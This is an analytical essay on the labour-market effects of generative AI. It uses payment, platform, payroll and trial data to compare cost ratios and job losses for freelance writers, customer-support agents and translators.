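Payment records show what companies actually do, beyond the potential savings measured in experiments. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used records from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, to follow businesses from 2021 to 2025. All of them had paid freelancers through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. The platforms' share of these businesses' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that had used the platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

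These totals alone can't give a cost ratio. AI spending grew by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of the increase must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers. Stevens instead sorted the companies into four groups by how heavily they had relied on the platforms before ChatGPT, and used difference-in-differences to compare the groups over time. By late 2025, the companies that had relied on freelancers most had cut the platforms' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than those that had relied on them least, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points more.

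Dividing the second change by the first gives the AI spending that accompanied each dollar cut from freelancers. Stevens reports $0.03, which implies a cost ratio of 33. His arithmetic isn't entirely consistent, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about $0.05, a ratio of 19, and he describes the saving as 20 to 25 times. All of these ratios are far above 5.3. But for the next group of companies, which had relied on freelancers somewhat less, the figure is $0.30, a ratio of 3.3. Stevens thinks the truth is probably between the two estimates, so the ratio could be above or below 5.3.

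The most dependent companies' spending on freelancers also fell for reasons other than AI. Stevens notes that it was already dropping between late 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Companies in the middle of a big freelance project in a given quarter will usually spend less later, whatever happens to technology. If half the fall had nothing to do with AI, the ratio would be about 17 rather than 33. Five sixths of the fall would have to be unrelated to AI for the ratio to drop to the threshold, so these other causes weaken the finding but probably don't overturn it.

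Staff time matters more. Ramp can see what a company pays OpenAI but not the hours its employees spend prompting, checking and rewriting, or the engineers and servers it may need to run its own AI systems. If a company replaces a $100 freelance job with $3 of AI, it can spend about $16 more on staff time and keep the ratio of freelance spending replaced to total cost above 5.3. That covers 24 minutes of work by an employee who costs $40 an hour. Many short articles would need less time than that, and a researched report would need much more.

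The figure also doesn't account for quality. A company that used to buy ten good articles and now generates ten mediocre ones spends less, but it isn't getting the same product at a lower price. The platforms sell programming, design and marketing too, so the figure isn't specific to text. On the other hand, companies use their AI subscriptions for much besides former freelance work, so replacing a freelancer actually costs less than Stevens's figure.

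Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences, and Ramp sells software that helps companies control their spending. A finding that companies can replace a dollar of labor with three cents of software is good publicity for Ramp. Ramp's customers may also be quicker than most companies to try new software.

### Which ratio applies

In most of these experiments people kept their tasks, so the ratios show what a company would save if it cut paid hours by the time gained.

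| Work | Checking that the ratio includes | Cost ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments lasting hours, GPT-5 tries first | Full review by an expert, who redoes failures | 1.2 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Assignments lasting hours, expert uses AI | Expert's own | 1.3 | Zeinali and colleagues |
| Ten-minute translations | Translator's own | 1.5 | Merali |
| Half-hour writing tasks | Writer's own, a few minutes | 1.7 | Noy and Zhang |
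| Full post-editing | One translator's own | 2.2 | Calculated from Slator |
| Assignments lasting hours, a model that never fails | Full review by an expert | 4.2 | Calculated from Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Work from freelance platforms | Unknown | 3.3 to 33 | Stevens |
| First drafts only | None | Over 100 | Calculated from Noy and Zhang |
| 100,000 words in an author's style | None | Over 300 | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
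| Assignments lasting hours, GPT-5 alone | None | 474 | Patwardhan and colleagues |

The ratio exceeds 5.3 only where nobody checks the text or nobody recorded the checking. When a professional reviews the output and is responsible for it, generative AI so far looks like so-so automation by this test, even if the model costs almost nothing. The models in the table are at least one generation old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that shortens the review only if the reviewer trusts the model enough to read less closely.

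Whether to trust GPT-5's work without review depends on what a mistake would cost. Other professionals rated about 3 percent of its losses to the expert as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most about 2 percent of all its assignments. Leaving aside work that is merely bad, a client who skips the $86 review saves money on average if a catastrophic mistake costs less than roughly $4,700. A shop that publishes a thousand product descriptions is safely below that and can use the ratios at the bottom of the table. A drug company that needs its dosage instructions in Spanish would be reckless to skip the review.

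## Customer support without the human agent

A client can pay someone to check a translation before it goes to print. When a company lets AI answer its customers alone, nobody reviews the replies before they are sent, and the customer is usually the first to discover a mistake. Acemoglu and Restrepo called this kind of automation so-so in 2019, when it mostly meant phone menus and chatbots that matched keywords to prewritten answers. Systems built on language models can do far more, but customers still do the checking, unpaid.

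### How the system handles a case

Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is late. The software finds her account and order, and searches the company's rules and help pages for passages about late parcels. It adds this information to the language model's instructions, because the model learned nothing about her order in training. This step, called retrieval, makes the model less likely to invent a policy, though it can still misread a real one.

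The model then asks the customer a question, answers her, or calls a function that the company's engineers have connected, such as one that tracks a parcel or pays a refund. The function carries out the task in the company's own systems and returns the result, and the model selects its next step. This repeats until the model solves the problem, the customer leaves or a person takes over.

A support system's connections to the company's other systems matter as much as its model. If it can explain the refund rules but can't issue a refund, it must pass every refund to a person. If it can issue refunds, it can also issue wrong ones, so the company may cap the amount. The company also has to decide when a person should take over and whether that person sees the conversation so far, since otherwise the customer has to start again.

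Wang and colleagues describe how the worker who supervises the AI's chats at Alibaba serves her own customers at the same time, so she can't read everything. A monitoring program checks the chats for problems the AI can't handle and for customers who are getting annoyed, and alerts her to take over. She can also step in without an alert.

### What a closed case can hide

Four measures matter most for such a system. The closure rate is the share of cases that end without a human agent. It is the easiest of the four to misread, because a customer who gives up counts the same as one whose problem the AI solved. The repeat rate is the share of customers who come back with the same problem within a set period, such as a week. Satisfaction is usually a rating at the end of the chat, which most customers skip (only 17 percent of chats in Alibaba's trial got one). Cost per case is the company's spending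 divided by the number of cases.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 customers a week, each with one problem. Human agents used to solve every problem in ten-minute calls that cost $6 each. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a range of $2 to $10 a call. The company now sends everyone to an AI first, at 50 cents a conversation. The AI passes 300 customers to a person and closes the other 700 cases, but it has solved only 400 of those 700.

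| What happens | Customers | Cost to the company | Customer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI solves the problem | 400 | $200 | 4 minutes |
| The AI passes the customer to a person | 300 | $1,950 | 17 minutes |
| The AI closes the case, and the customer calls again and reaches a person | 240 | $1,560 | 22 minutes |
| The AI closes the case, and the customer gives up | 60 | $30 | 6 minutes |

The company reports a closure rate of 70 percent. If it assumes that each closed case saved a $6 call, it calculates that $500 of software replaced $4,200 of human work, a cost ratio of 8.4, which is well above the short-run threshold of 5.3. But 240 of the customers whose cases were closed called again and reached a person, so the software replaced only $2,760 of human work, and the ratio is 5.5. The company's accounts list the repeat calls as ordinary calls, and nobody there has to connect them with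 the AI.

The company's accounts leave out the customers' costs. Customers spent 12,340 minutes on their problems instead of 10,000, and at $20 an hour the extra 39 hours are worth $780. If the 60 who gave up each lost $25 because something they had paid for still didn't work, that adds $1,500. With the $500 for software, the total is $2,780, so the true ratio is about 1. Society has saved almost nothing, even though the automation looks brilliant in the company's accounts.

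These results depend on the 300 false closures. If the AI had solved all 700 cases, the ratio would be 8.4 and customers would have saved 35 hours in total. A company can distinguish the two situations only by tracking the repeat rate and customers' time.

### Seventeen days at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues studied Alibaba's trial, which ran from August 15 to 31, 2024. Their data cover 680,676 chats, including some from the two weeks before the trial. For standard problems, workers who had the AI had 16.8 percent shorter chats than those who didn't, and customers were about equally likely to return within seven days. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. This is an average, and the AI's chats differed widely depending on how they ended.

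| How the AI's chat ended | Share of the AI's chats | Length of chat | Customers returning within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The program passed on a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
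| The program passed on an annoyed customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

When the AI completed a chat without a human agent, customers spent about a third as long as they did with a person and came back no more often. The AI therefore seems to have resolved most of these customers' problems, but it completed few chats alone. These customers still gave much lower ratings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way the AI communicated.

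The other 65 percent of customers spent longer than if a person had helped them from the start. If every kind of chat would have lasted the trial's average of 7.7 minutes without the AI, the AI still saved an average of about 45 seconds per customer across all its customers.

The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence than the overall result. Alibaba assigned workers to the AI at random, but which customers got annoyed was not random. Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's chats to a similar one handled by a person, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. These characteristics can't fully measure a customer's temper, and some of the annoyed customers would probably have given a person a low rating too.

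Supervisors made less effort with annoyed customers, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and looking less actively for solutions than in other chats they took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the supervisors thought these chats were beyond saving, since the program usually alerted them late, after several failed exchanges. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so much earlier, and their customers were less unhappy. A company that hands chats over only when the AI has clearly failed therefore gets less effort from the supervisors it still pays.

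The AI also helped with chats it didn't handle. Workers with access to it switched away from their own customers less often, finished those chats 1.8 percent faster and got ratings 0.09 points higher. Chat time fell by 3.2 percent overall, with no clear change in quality. Because people still handled about 94 percent of the chats, more of this saving seems to have come from their own work than from the AI's. The AI finished about 2 percent of all chats by itself.

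Wang and colleagues don't report the system's cost, so the trial gives no cost ratio. The trial is also more than two years old, and current models could probably finish many more chats alone.

### Companies that cut their support staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known early claims. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two thirds of its customer chats in the first month, the equivalent of the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected $40 million in extra profit that year. Klarna produced these figures itself, based on a single month of use. The assistant may also have handled easier problems than the human agents did, which would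 make its times look better by comparison.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using its AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Critics of AI often cite Klarna as a company that replaced its agents and regretted it, but it seems to have cut slightly too far and then corrected that, while keeping most of the savings.

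The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more completely. In July 2025 it planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers keep them. Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cut. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, which is the work of roughly a dozen full-time agents once breaks and training are included.

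Salesforce, an American software company, reports a much larger cut that it has not reversed. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Some of the 4,000 moved to other jobs in the company. Salesforce sells the software that replaced them, so it has an interest in describing the change as a success.

The big outsourcing companies expect more modest savings, at least for now. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, TP aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, which is under 2 percent of its revenue of roughly €10 billion. The chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Across a whole support budget, the old cost would then be 1.3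 to 2 times the new one, though the ratio could be much higher for calls that AI handles entirely. Both companies' figures are plans or predictions.

These cases can't show how often replacement works, because the companies themselves produced nearly all the numbers and have reason to announce that they saved money but not that they rehired agents. The Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public largely because a union fought it.

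### A smaller industry worldwide, a larger one in the Philippines

Revelio Labs, which estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after more than a decade without such a fall. The decline started in rich countries and was still getting steeper. In middle-income countries, call center jobs had grown about as fast as other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing.

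That comparison is suggestive, because a general slump should have hurt other office jobs too. But it can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes specific to call centers, such as self-service apps. Call center workers in poorer countries may also be less likely than other office workers to keep an online profile up to date.

Few of the people who leave move into better jobs. Of those who change jobs in the middle-income countries, 10.8 percent go into technical support, software, data or "customer success" (helping business clients get more out of a product), and their median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that displaced workers can move to other tasks without loss, but that isn't true for most of these workers.

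The Philippines, where outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people, seems to contradict the global trend. Call centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). The industry's own trade group published the total, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

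Both figures could be right. The Philippine total includes office work such as processing forms, and the country may be gaining calls that used to go to agents in richer countries. Punongbayan points out that AI could have displaced workers even though the total is growing, since companies can cut some positions while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI.

Growth in the Philippine industry is also slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue from services exports is still rising faster than employment. The industry had planned to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 and now expects 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an overambitious plan, which required growth of 9.6 percent a year, compared with 3.7 percent in 2025. He says the cut doesn't by itself prove that AI has reduced employment.

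### Fewer American agents on higher pay

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by roughly 9 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites a different bureau count that shows a smaller fall, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 now.

The median wage, meanwhile, rose about 19 percent, from $18.16 an hour in May 2022 to $21.53 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose about 10 percent, so agents' pay bought about 8 percent more. Together with the fall in employment, this suggests that the total wage bill, adjusted for inflation, fell by only about 2 percent. By the economists' measure, demand for American support agents has hardly fallen so far, even though hundreds of thousands of jobs have gone.

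This looks like what happened to accounting clerks, whose numbers fell and whose pay rose after software took over their simpler tasks. But the median wage rises when companies stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Pay also rose quickly in many low-wage jobs in those years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the bureau's wage survey isn't designed for comparisons over time.

The work may have changed as well. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023, employers posted fewer jobs made up of tasks that AI could speed up, and they also removed such tasks from the jobs they kept advertising. Removing tasks accounted for about 39 percent of the fall in exposure to AI. The study covers the whole economy and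 doesn't single out customer support, but the same thing could happen there, with AI handling password resets and people taking the angry or complicated calls.

### The youngest agents

The fall in American support jobs is concentrated among young people. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of customer service representatives has declined among workers aged 22 to 30 and grown in every older age group, according to payroll data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same pattern across occupations exposed to AI. They put the shortfall among the youngest workers at 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

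Companies produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Among those already employed, the rate of losing or leaving a job has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Companies can shrink American call centers quickly without layoffs because yearly staff turnover is 30 to 45 percent, according to Contact Center Pipeline. Base pay has followed much the same trend in exposed and other occupations, although the records leave out bonuses.

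The main rival explanation is interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies usually hire less when borrowing costs more. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies that found hiring in exposed occupations falling after the Fed's move but before ChatGPT. The AI models of 2022 were also too weak to replace many people.

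Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates. In the data with the longest comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and adjusting for rate sensitivity changed that only to 17.8. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so they concede that it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work.

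Using government hiring records at the US Census Bureau, Tucker (2026) estimates in *You're (not) Hired* that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. He found no evidence that interest rates explain the rapid drop in hiring at the most exposed employers.

Pandemic over-hiring also explains some of the fall, but less than one might expect. Young employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points relative to them. The first 13 points of that fall brought the gap back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward.

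Two findings are stronger evidence against AI as the main cause. First, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 17.9-point gap shrinks to 9.1 points. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. The education objection matters less for support agents, who rarely need a degree, and a similar gap appears among occupations with few graduates. Second, a large government survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance, while the payroll records show 13.2 points for the same years. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

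The dashboard reports that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier losses mostly to causes other than AI. SIEPR draws a similar conclusion, since by 2024 the models were much better and far more companies were using them. This compromise seems the most reasonable reading, though AI's share of the later decline is still unknown.

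For support agents, offshoring is harder to rule out than interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank telling, so offshoring can't explain the whole pattern. But companies can move a call center almost anywhere, and they were doing so long before ChatGPT. The older agents' gains don't rule out offshoring either. If a company sends its new work to Manila and keeps its current American agents, it hires fewer Americans, and most of the people it would have hired are young.

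AI may also be speeding up the offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor between countries more easily when language is less of a barrier. The assistant that raised agents' productivity by 15 percent improved the English of agents in the Philippines more than that of agents in the United States, which makes it easier for American companies to use Philippine agents. An American agent could then lose her job because of AI even though a person still does all her tasks, and her job loss would look the same in payroll records and headcounts as that of someone replaced by a chatbot.

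## What has happened to the work and pay of writers and translators

About two thirds of American writers are self-employed, so payroll records, which clearly show the decline in support jobs, miss most of what happens to writers. A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone or waiting for anyone to quit. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, this makes online freelance platforms a good place to look for AI's first effects. Contracts there are short, and one job is often a single task, such as proofreading a brochure. An employee's job also includes meetings, emails and clients, which AI can't take over as easily.

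### The first months after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used difference-in-differences to compare people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After the release, the writers' monthly number of jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to the others. Both gaps were still widening when the data ended.

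The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Hui and colleagues also found almost the same losses among designers after image generators came out in the spring and summer of 2022, which makes it less likely that something specific to writing caused the result.

The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss of work. Most freelancers start no job in a given month, and the formula that Hui and colleagues used to keep those months in the data doesn't give a true percentage when so many values are zero. On their simpler measure, the chance that a writer started at least one job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth of its earlier level. The loss in dollars is small because the average freelancer in the sample earned around $200 a month on the platform.

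Hui and colleagues saw the profiles only as they stood in April 2023, so their data leave out anyone who had already closed an account. They also couldn't see whether writers found work elsewhere. ChatGPT must have affected some of the comparison group too, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

The study's finding about the best freelancers attracted the most attention. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reported that top performers lost the most, with income falling an additional 1.7 percent for every 1 percent of past earnings. That can't be literally true, because a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would lose more than her whole income. The figure makes sense if it refers to the logarithm of past earnings, in which case a writer who had earned 2.7 times as much as another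 would lose an extra 1.7 percent.

The paper is also more cautious than the press release, calling the evidence that top freelancers lost the most "suggestive" because many of the estimates could be due to chance. It has stronger evidence that a good track record did not protect freelancers, which fits Siddiq and Zhang's later finding that skill and reputation now count for less on Upwork.

### Which jobs clients stopped posting

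Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured client demand rather than freelancers' earnings. They grouped nearly 1.4 million job posts from a large platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023, by the skills clients listed. Their comparison group was data entry, video and audio work, which they expected language models to affect less. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen 21 percent relative to that group. Writing fell most, by about 30 percent.

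Demirci and colleagues also counted Google searches that combined "ChatGPT" with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Job posts fell further in the types of work where these searches had grown more, which a general slump in freelancing wouldn't explain. They left out translation because tools like Google Translate had already affected it.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, included translation and looked at much narrower kinds of work. They sorted more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups by skill, then used a language model to label each group and checked its answers themselves. They called work "substitutable" if someone without expertise could do it about as well with a language model, "complementary" if only an expert could do it well but a model's help would at least halve the time, and "unaffected"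 otherwise. The 12 substitutable groups were mostly writing and translation.

After ChatGPT's release, posts for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to unaffected work. Part of that gap comes from growth elsewhere, since posts for unaffected work rose by 17 percent. Posts for substitutable work ended up about 11 percent below their earlier level. (Teutloff and colleagues give 7 percent, but they subtract one percentage from the other when the two changes should multiply.)

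The fall was clear only for jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less, which made up half of all substitutable posts. These short jobs fell by about 25 percent relative to unaffected work. Longer jobs fell by between 6 and 13 percent, which could be due to chance.

The type of text also mattered a lot:

| Work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages | −59% |
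| Real estate texts | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog articles | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | No clear fall |

Teutloff and colleagues warn that the estimates for single groups are noisy, so small differences between them mean little. But the top and bottom of the table fit the earlier evidence on how hard AI output is to check. A business owner already knows the facts about her own company, so she can check a page about it in a minute. Translation posts fell too, even though clients can't judge a translation into a language they don't read, so some apparently decided not to check.

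Job posts for writing fell by 20 to 30 percent in most of these estimates, while writers' earnings fell by about 5 percent. These figures are compatible because as few as a quarter of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to a hire, so many of the missing posts would never have paid anyone. Many of the missing jobs were also short and presumably cheap. The earnings estimate, from Hui and colleagues, ends earlier and leaves out people who had given up. The number of posts is therefore a better measure of client demand, while the earnings figure better reflects how the writers who stayed were doing in early 2023.

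### Still falling in 2026

The newest platform data come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Upwork posts for content writing, such as blog articles and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as posts in general. Over the next year, content writing's share of all posts fell by 31 percent, from 1.84 to 1.27 percent, and the share for professional and business writing fell from 0.51 to 0.41 percent.

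The number of content-writing posts probably fell, along with their share of all posts. A category's share can shrink because others grow, and app development and video did grow. But if the number of content-writing posts had stayed the same, the total number of posts would have had to rise by 45 percent in a year to produce the drop in share. That seems unlikely, because the total had fallen for the previous two years.

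Chin and colleagues describe these trends but do not try to prove what caused them. Content writing made up over 14 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, so many people now seem to write such texts themselves with AI. OpenAI and Upwork had no reason to exaggerate the fall in writing work, since both would like to show that clients still need freelancers alongside ChatGPT.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The figure comes from the Online Labour Index, which also supplied Teutloff and colleagues' data. They found a 23 percent relative fall for Western European languages, which corresponds to roughly 10 percent fewer posts in absolute terms after ten months, so the decline seems to have deepened a great deal in the second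 year. The comparison is rough because the index covers several platforms and all languages. The 50 percent figure also has no comparison group, so part of the fall may reflect a general decline in online freelancing.

| Study | What it measured | Time after ChatGPT's release | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writers' monthly earnings | 5 months | Less affected occupations | −5% |
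| Demirci and colleagues | Writing posts | 8 months | Data entry, video and audio posts | −30% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts for substitutable work | 10 months | Posts for unaffected work | −24% |
| Financial Times | New translation projects | 2 years | Nothing | Almost −50% |
| Chin and colleagues | Content writing's share of posts | From early 2025 to early 2026 | All posts | −31% |

The last row covers a single year, so the fall it shows comes on top of earlier ones. The later results are weaker evidence about causes than the earlier ones because researchers no longer have a clean comparison group. Data entry, for example, which Demirci and colleagues treated as a job AI would barely affect, lost more than a fifth of its share on Upwork in the same year. Still, the trend is consistent with Stevens's finding that more than half of the businesses that used freelance platforms in mid-2022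 had stopped paying them three years later.

### Competition and the price of a job

Freelancers in the kinds of work most exposed to ChatGPT faced more competition for each job. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied every job, bid and payment on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They found that the number of jobs in these kinds of work fell by more than the supply of freelancers, so each job attracted more bids. Teutloff and colleagues similarly found that applicants per post rose by about 22 percent relative to unaffected work, almost entirely because there were fewer posts.

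Some freelancers moved into programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to enter and which paid an average of $345 a job, compared with $239 for other work. Liu and colleagues found that those who moved mostly already had better ratings and earned more per bid, and that moving raised their earnings. A writer with a strong record may therefore have better prospects than the fall in writing jobs suggests, but only if she shifts mainly to other work. AI was also reducing demand for programming, so moving there may not be safe.

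The platform data don't show a clear fall in prices, though more competition should push them down. Clients who stated a budget for substitutable work offered about 12 percent less relative to unaffected work, but that difference could be due to chance. Posted budgets are also a weak measure of pay, since a client and a freelancer can settle on less.

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of whom worked in marketing and writing, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both. Most of those who saw replacement thought it would mainly affect others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in other fields.

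One woman who does search engine optimization and social media marketing said that clients now offer her less, telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use this argument to push down pay even if they don't use AI or are wrong about what it can do, as long as the freelancer can't be sure of finding another client. A man who had moved from graphic design to academic writing recalled an unwritten rule in his circle that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but he said people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

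Hasan calls this the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the price falls along with the time the work takes. This would explain how AI can save each writer the 40 percent of time that Noy and Zhang found, yet leave writers as a group no better off. If a text takes half as long and pays half as much, the writer's hourly pay is the same, but she needs twice as many orders to fill her week.

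His evidence shows that this happens but not how often. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, none said that using AI had lowered their own prices, and 25 were students he had found through personal contacts and Facebook groups.

### Translators after Google Translate

Translators have competed with free software for much longer than writers have. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied what happened to American translators after Google released Google Translate as a mobile app in 2010. They measured the effect of an older and weaker tool than generative AI.

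Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labor markets where people used Google Translate to different degrees, because everyone in the country could download the app at the same time and there was no group without access. Translator employment declined in areas where people used it more. Employers also asked less often for foreign language skills, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. This matters beyond translation because bilingual secretaries and sales assistants also earn something for knowing a language.

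Places differ in more than their use of the app. A city with many immigrants may have both more translators and more people who use the app, and a place that is short of translators may turn to the app for that reason. To address this, Frey and Llanos-Paredes used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the app but has no other connection to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the app should have had no effect, to see whether the method finds one anyway. Both methods supported the original result.

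Comparing places also misses work that translators lose elsewhere, and these checks can't fix that. Translators sell much of their work at a distance, so when a company in Ohio starts using Google Translate, the person who loses the order may live in New York.

Evidence from job advertisements seems to point the other way. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job postings for language professionals. The data also appear in the OECD's *Not lost in translation*, which covers ten countries from 2015 to 2019. But the apps could still have held back growth in postings, because trade, migration and online video all create more text to translate. Job advertisements also leave out freelancers.

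American employment data fit the idea of lost growth. According to the Financial Times, the number of interpreters and translators grew quickly until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing. Their pay relative to the national average peaked at about the same time. More recently their number has fallen, and by 2026 translators' share of all American jobs was almost 20 percent below its peak. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy.

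These figures cover only employees. They also combine translators with interpreters, whose work on video calls is growing, so document translators have probably lost more than the totals suggest. But the fall began about five years ago, roughly a year before ChatGPT, so older translation software must be responsible for some of it.

### Half the rate for checking

Many translation agencies now pay freelancers for post-editing instead of translating from scratch. A translator who turns English subtitles into Czech told the Financial Times that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50 for post-editing. Another, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

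Whether an hour of work then pays less depends on how much faster post-editing is. A translator whose rate falls by half has to work twice as fast to earn the same per hour, and one whose rate falls by 70 percent has to work 3.3 times as fast. The post-editor who told Slator how many words he corrects was about 2.2 times as fast as a typical translator when the result had to match human quality, and 3.2 times as fast when a light edit was enough. At those speeds, hourly pay would change like this:

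| Cut in the rate | Full post-editing | Light post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10% | +60% |
| 70% | −34% | −4% |

The table is only a rough guide, because it combines one man's speeds with other people's rates, and subtitles are different from documents. But it shows why translators disagree about post-editing. It also shows that the pay system rewards careless work, since at the same rate a translator who checks lightly earns about 45 percent more per hour than one who checks thoroughly. One translator told the Financial Times that she had to rush to protect her hourly pay while worrying about every error she might miss.

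Other translators don't think post-editing is faster. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, said checking a draft properly is two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. If it takes him as long as translating did, his hourly pay has halved.

A translator whose hourly earnings rise can still earn less over a year if there is less work. If clients order the same number of words as before, post-editing is 2.2 times as fast as translating from scratch, and the rate per word halves, five translators can do the work that used to occupy 11. Those five earn 10 percent more, the other six have no work, and the total paid to translators falls by half.

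Leaving aside the cost of the software, an agency that pays $1.50 instead of $5 has a cost ratio of 3.3, and one that halves its rate has a ratio of 2. Both are below the short-run threshold of 5.3, so post-editing looks like so-so automation from the agency's side too.

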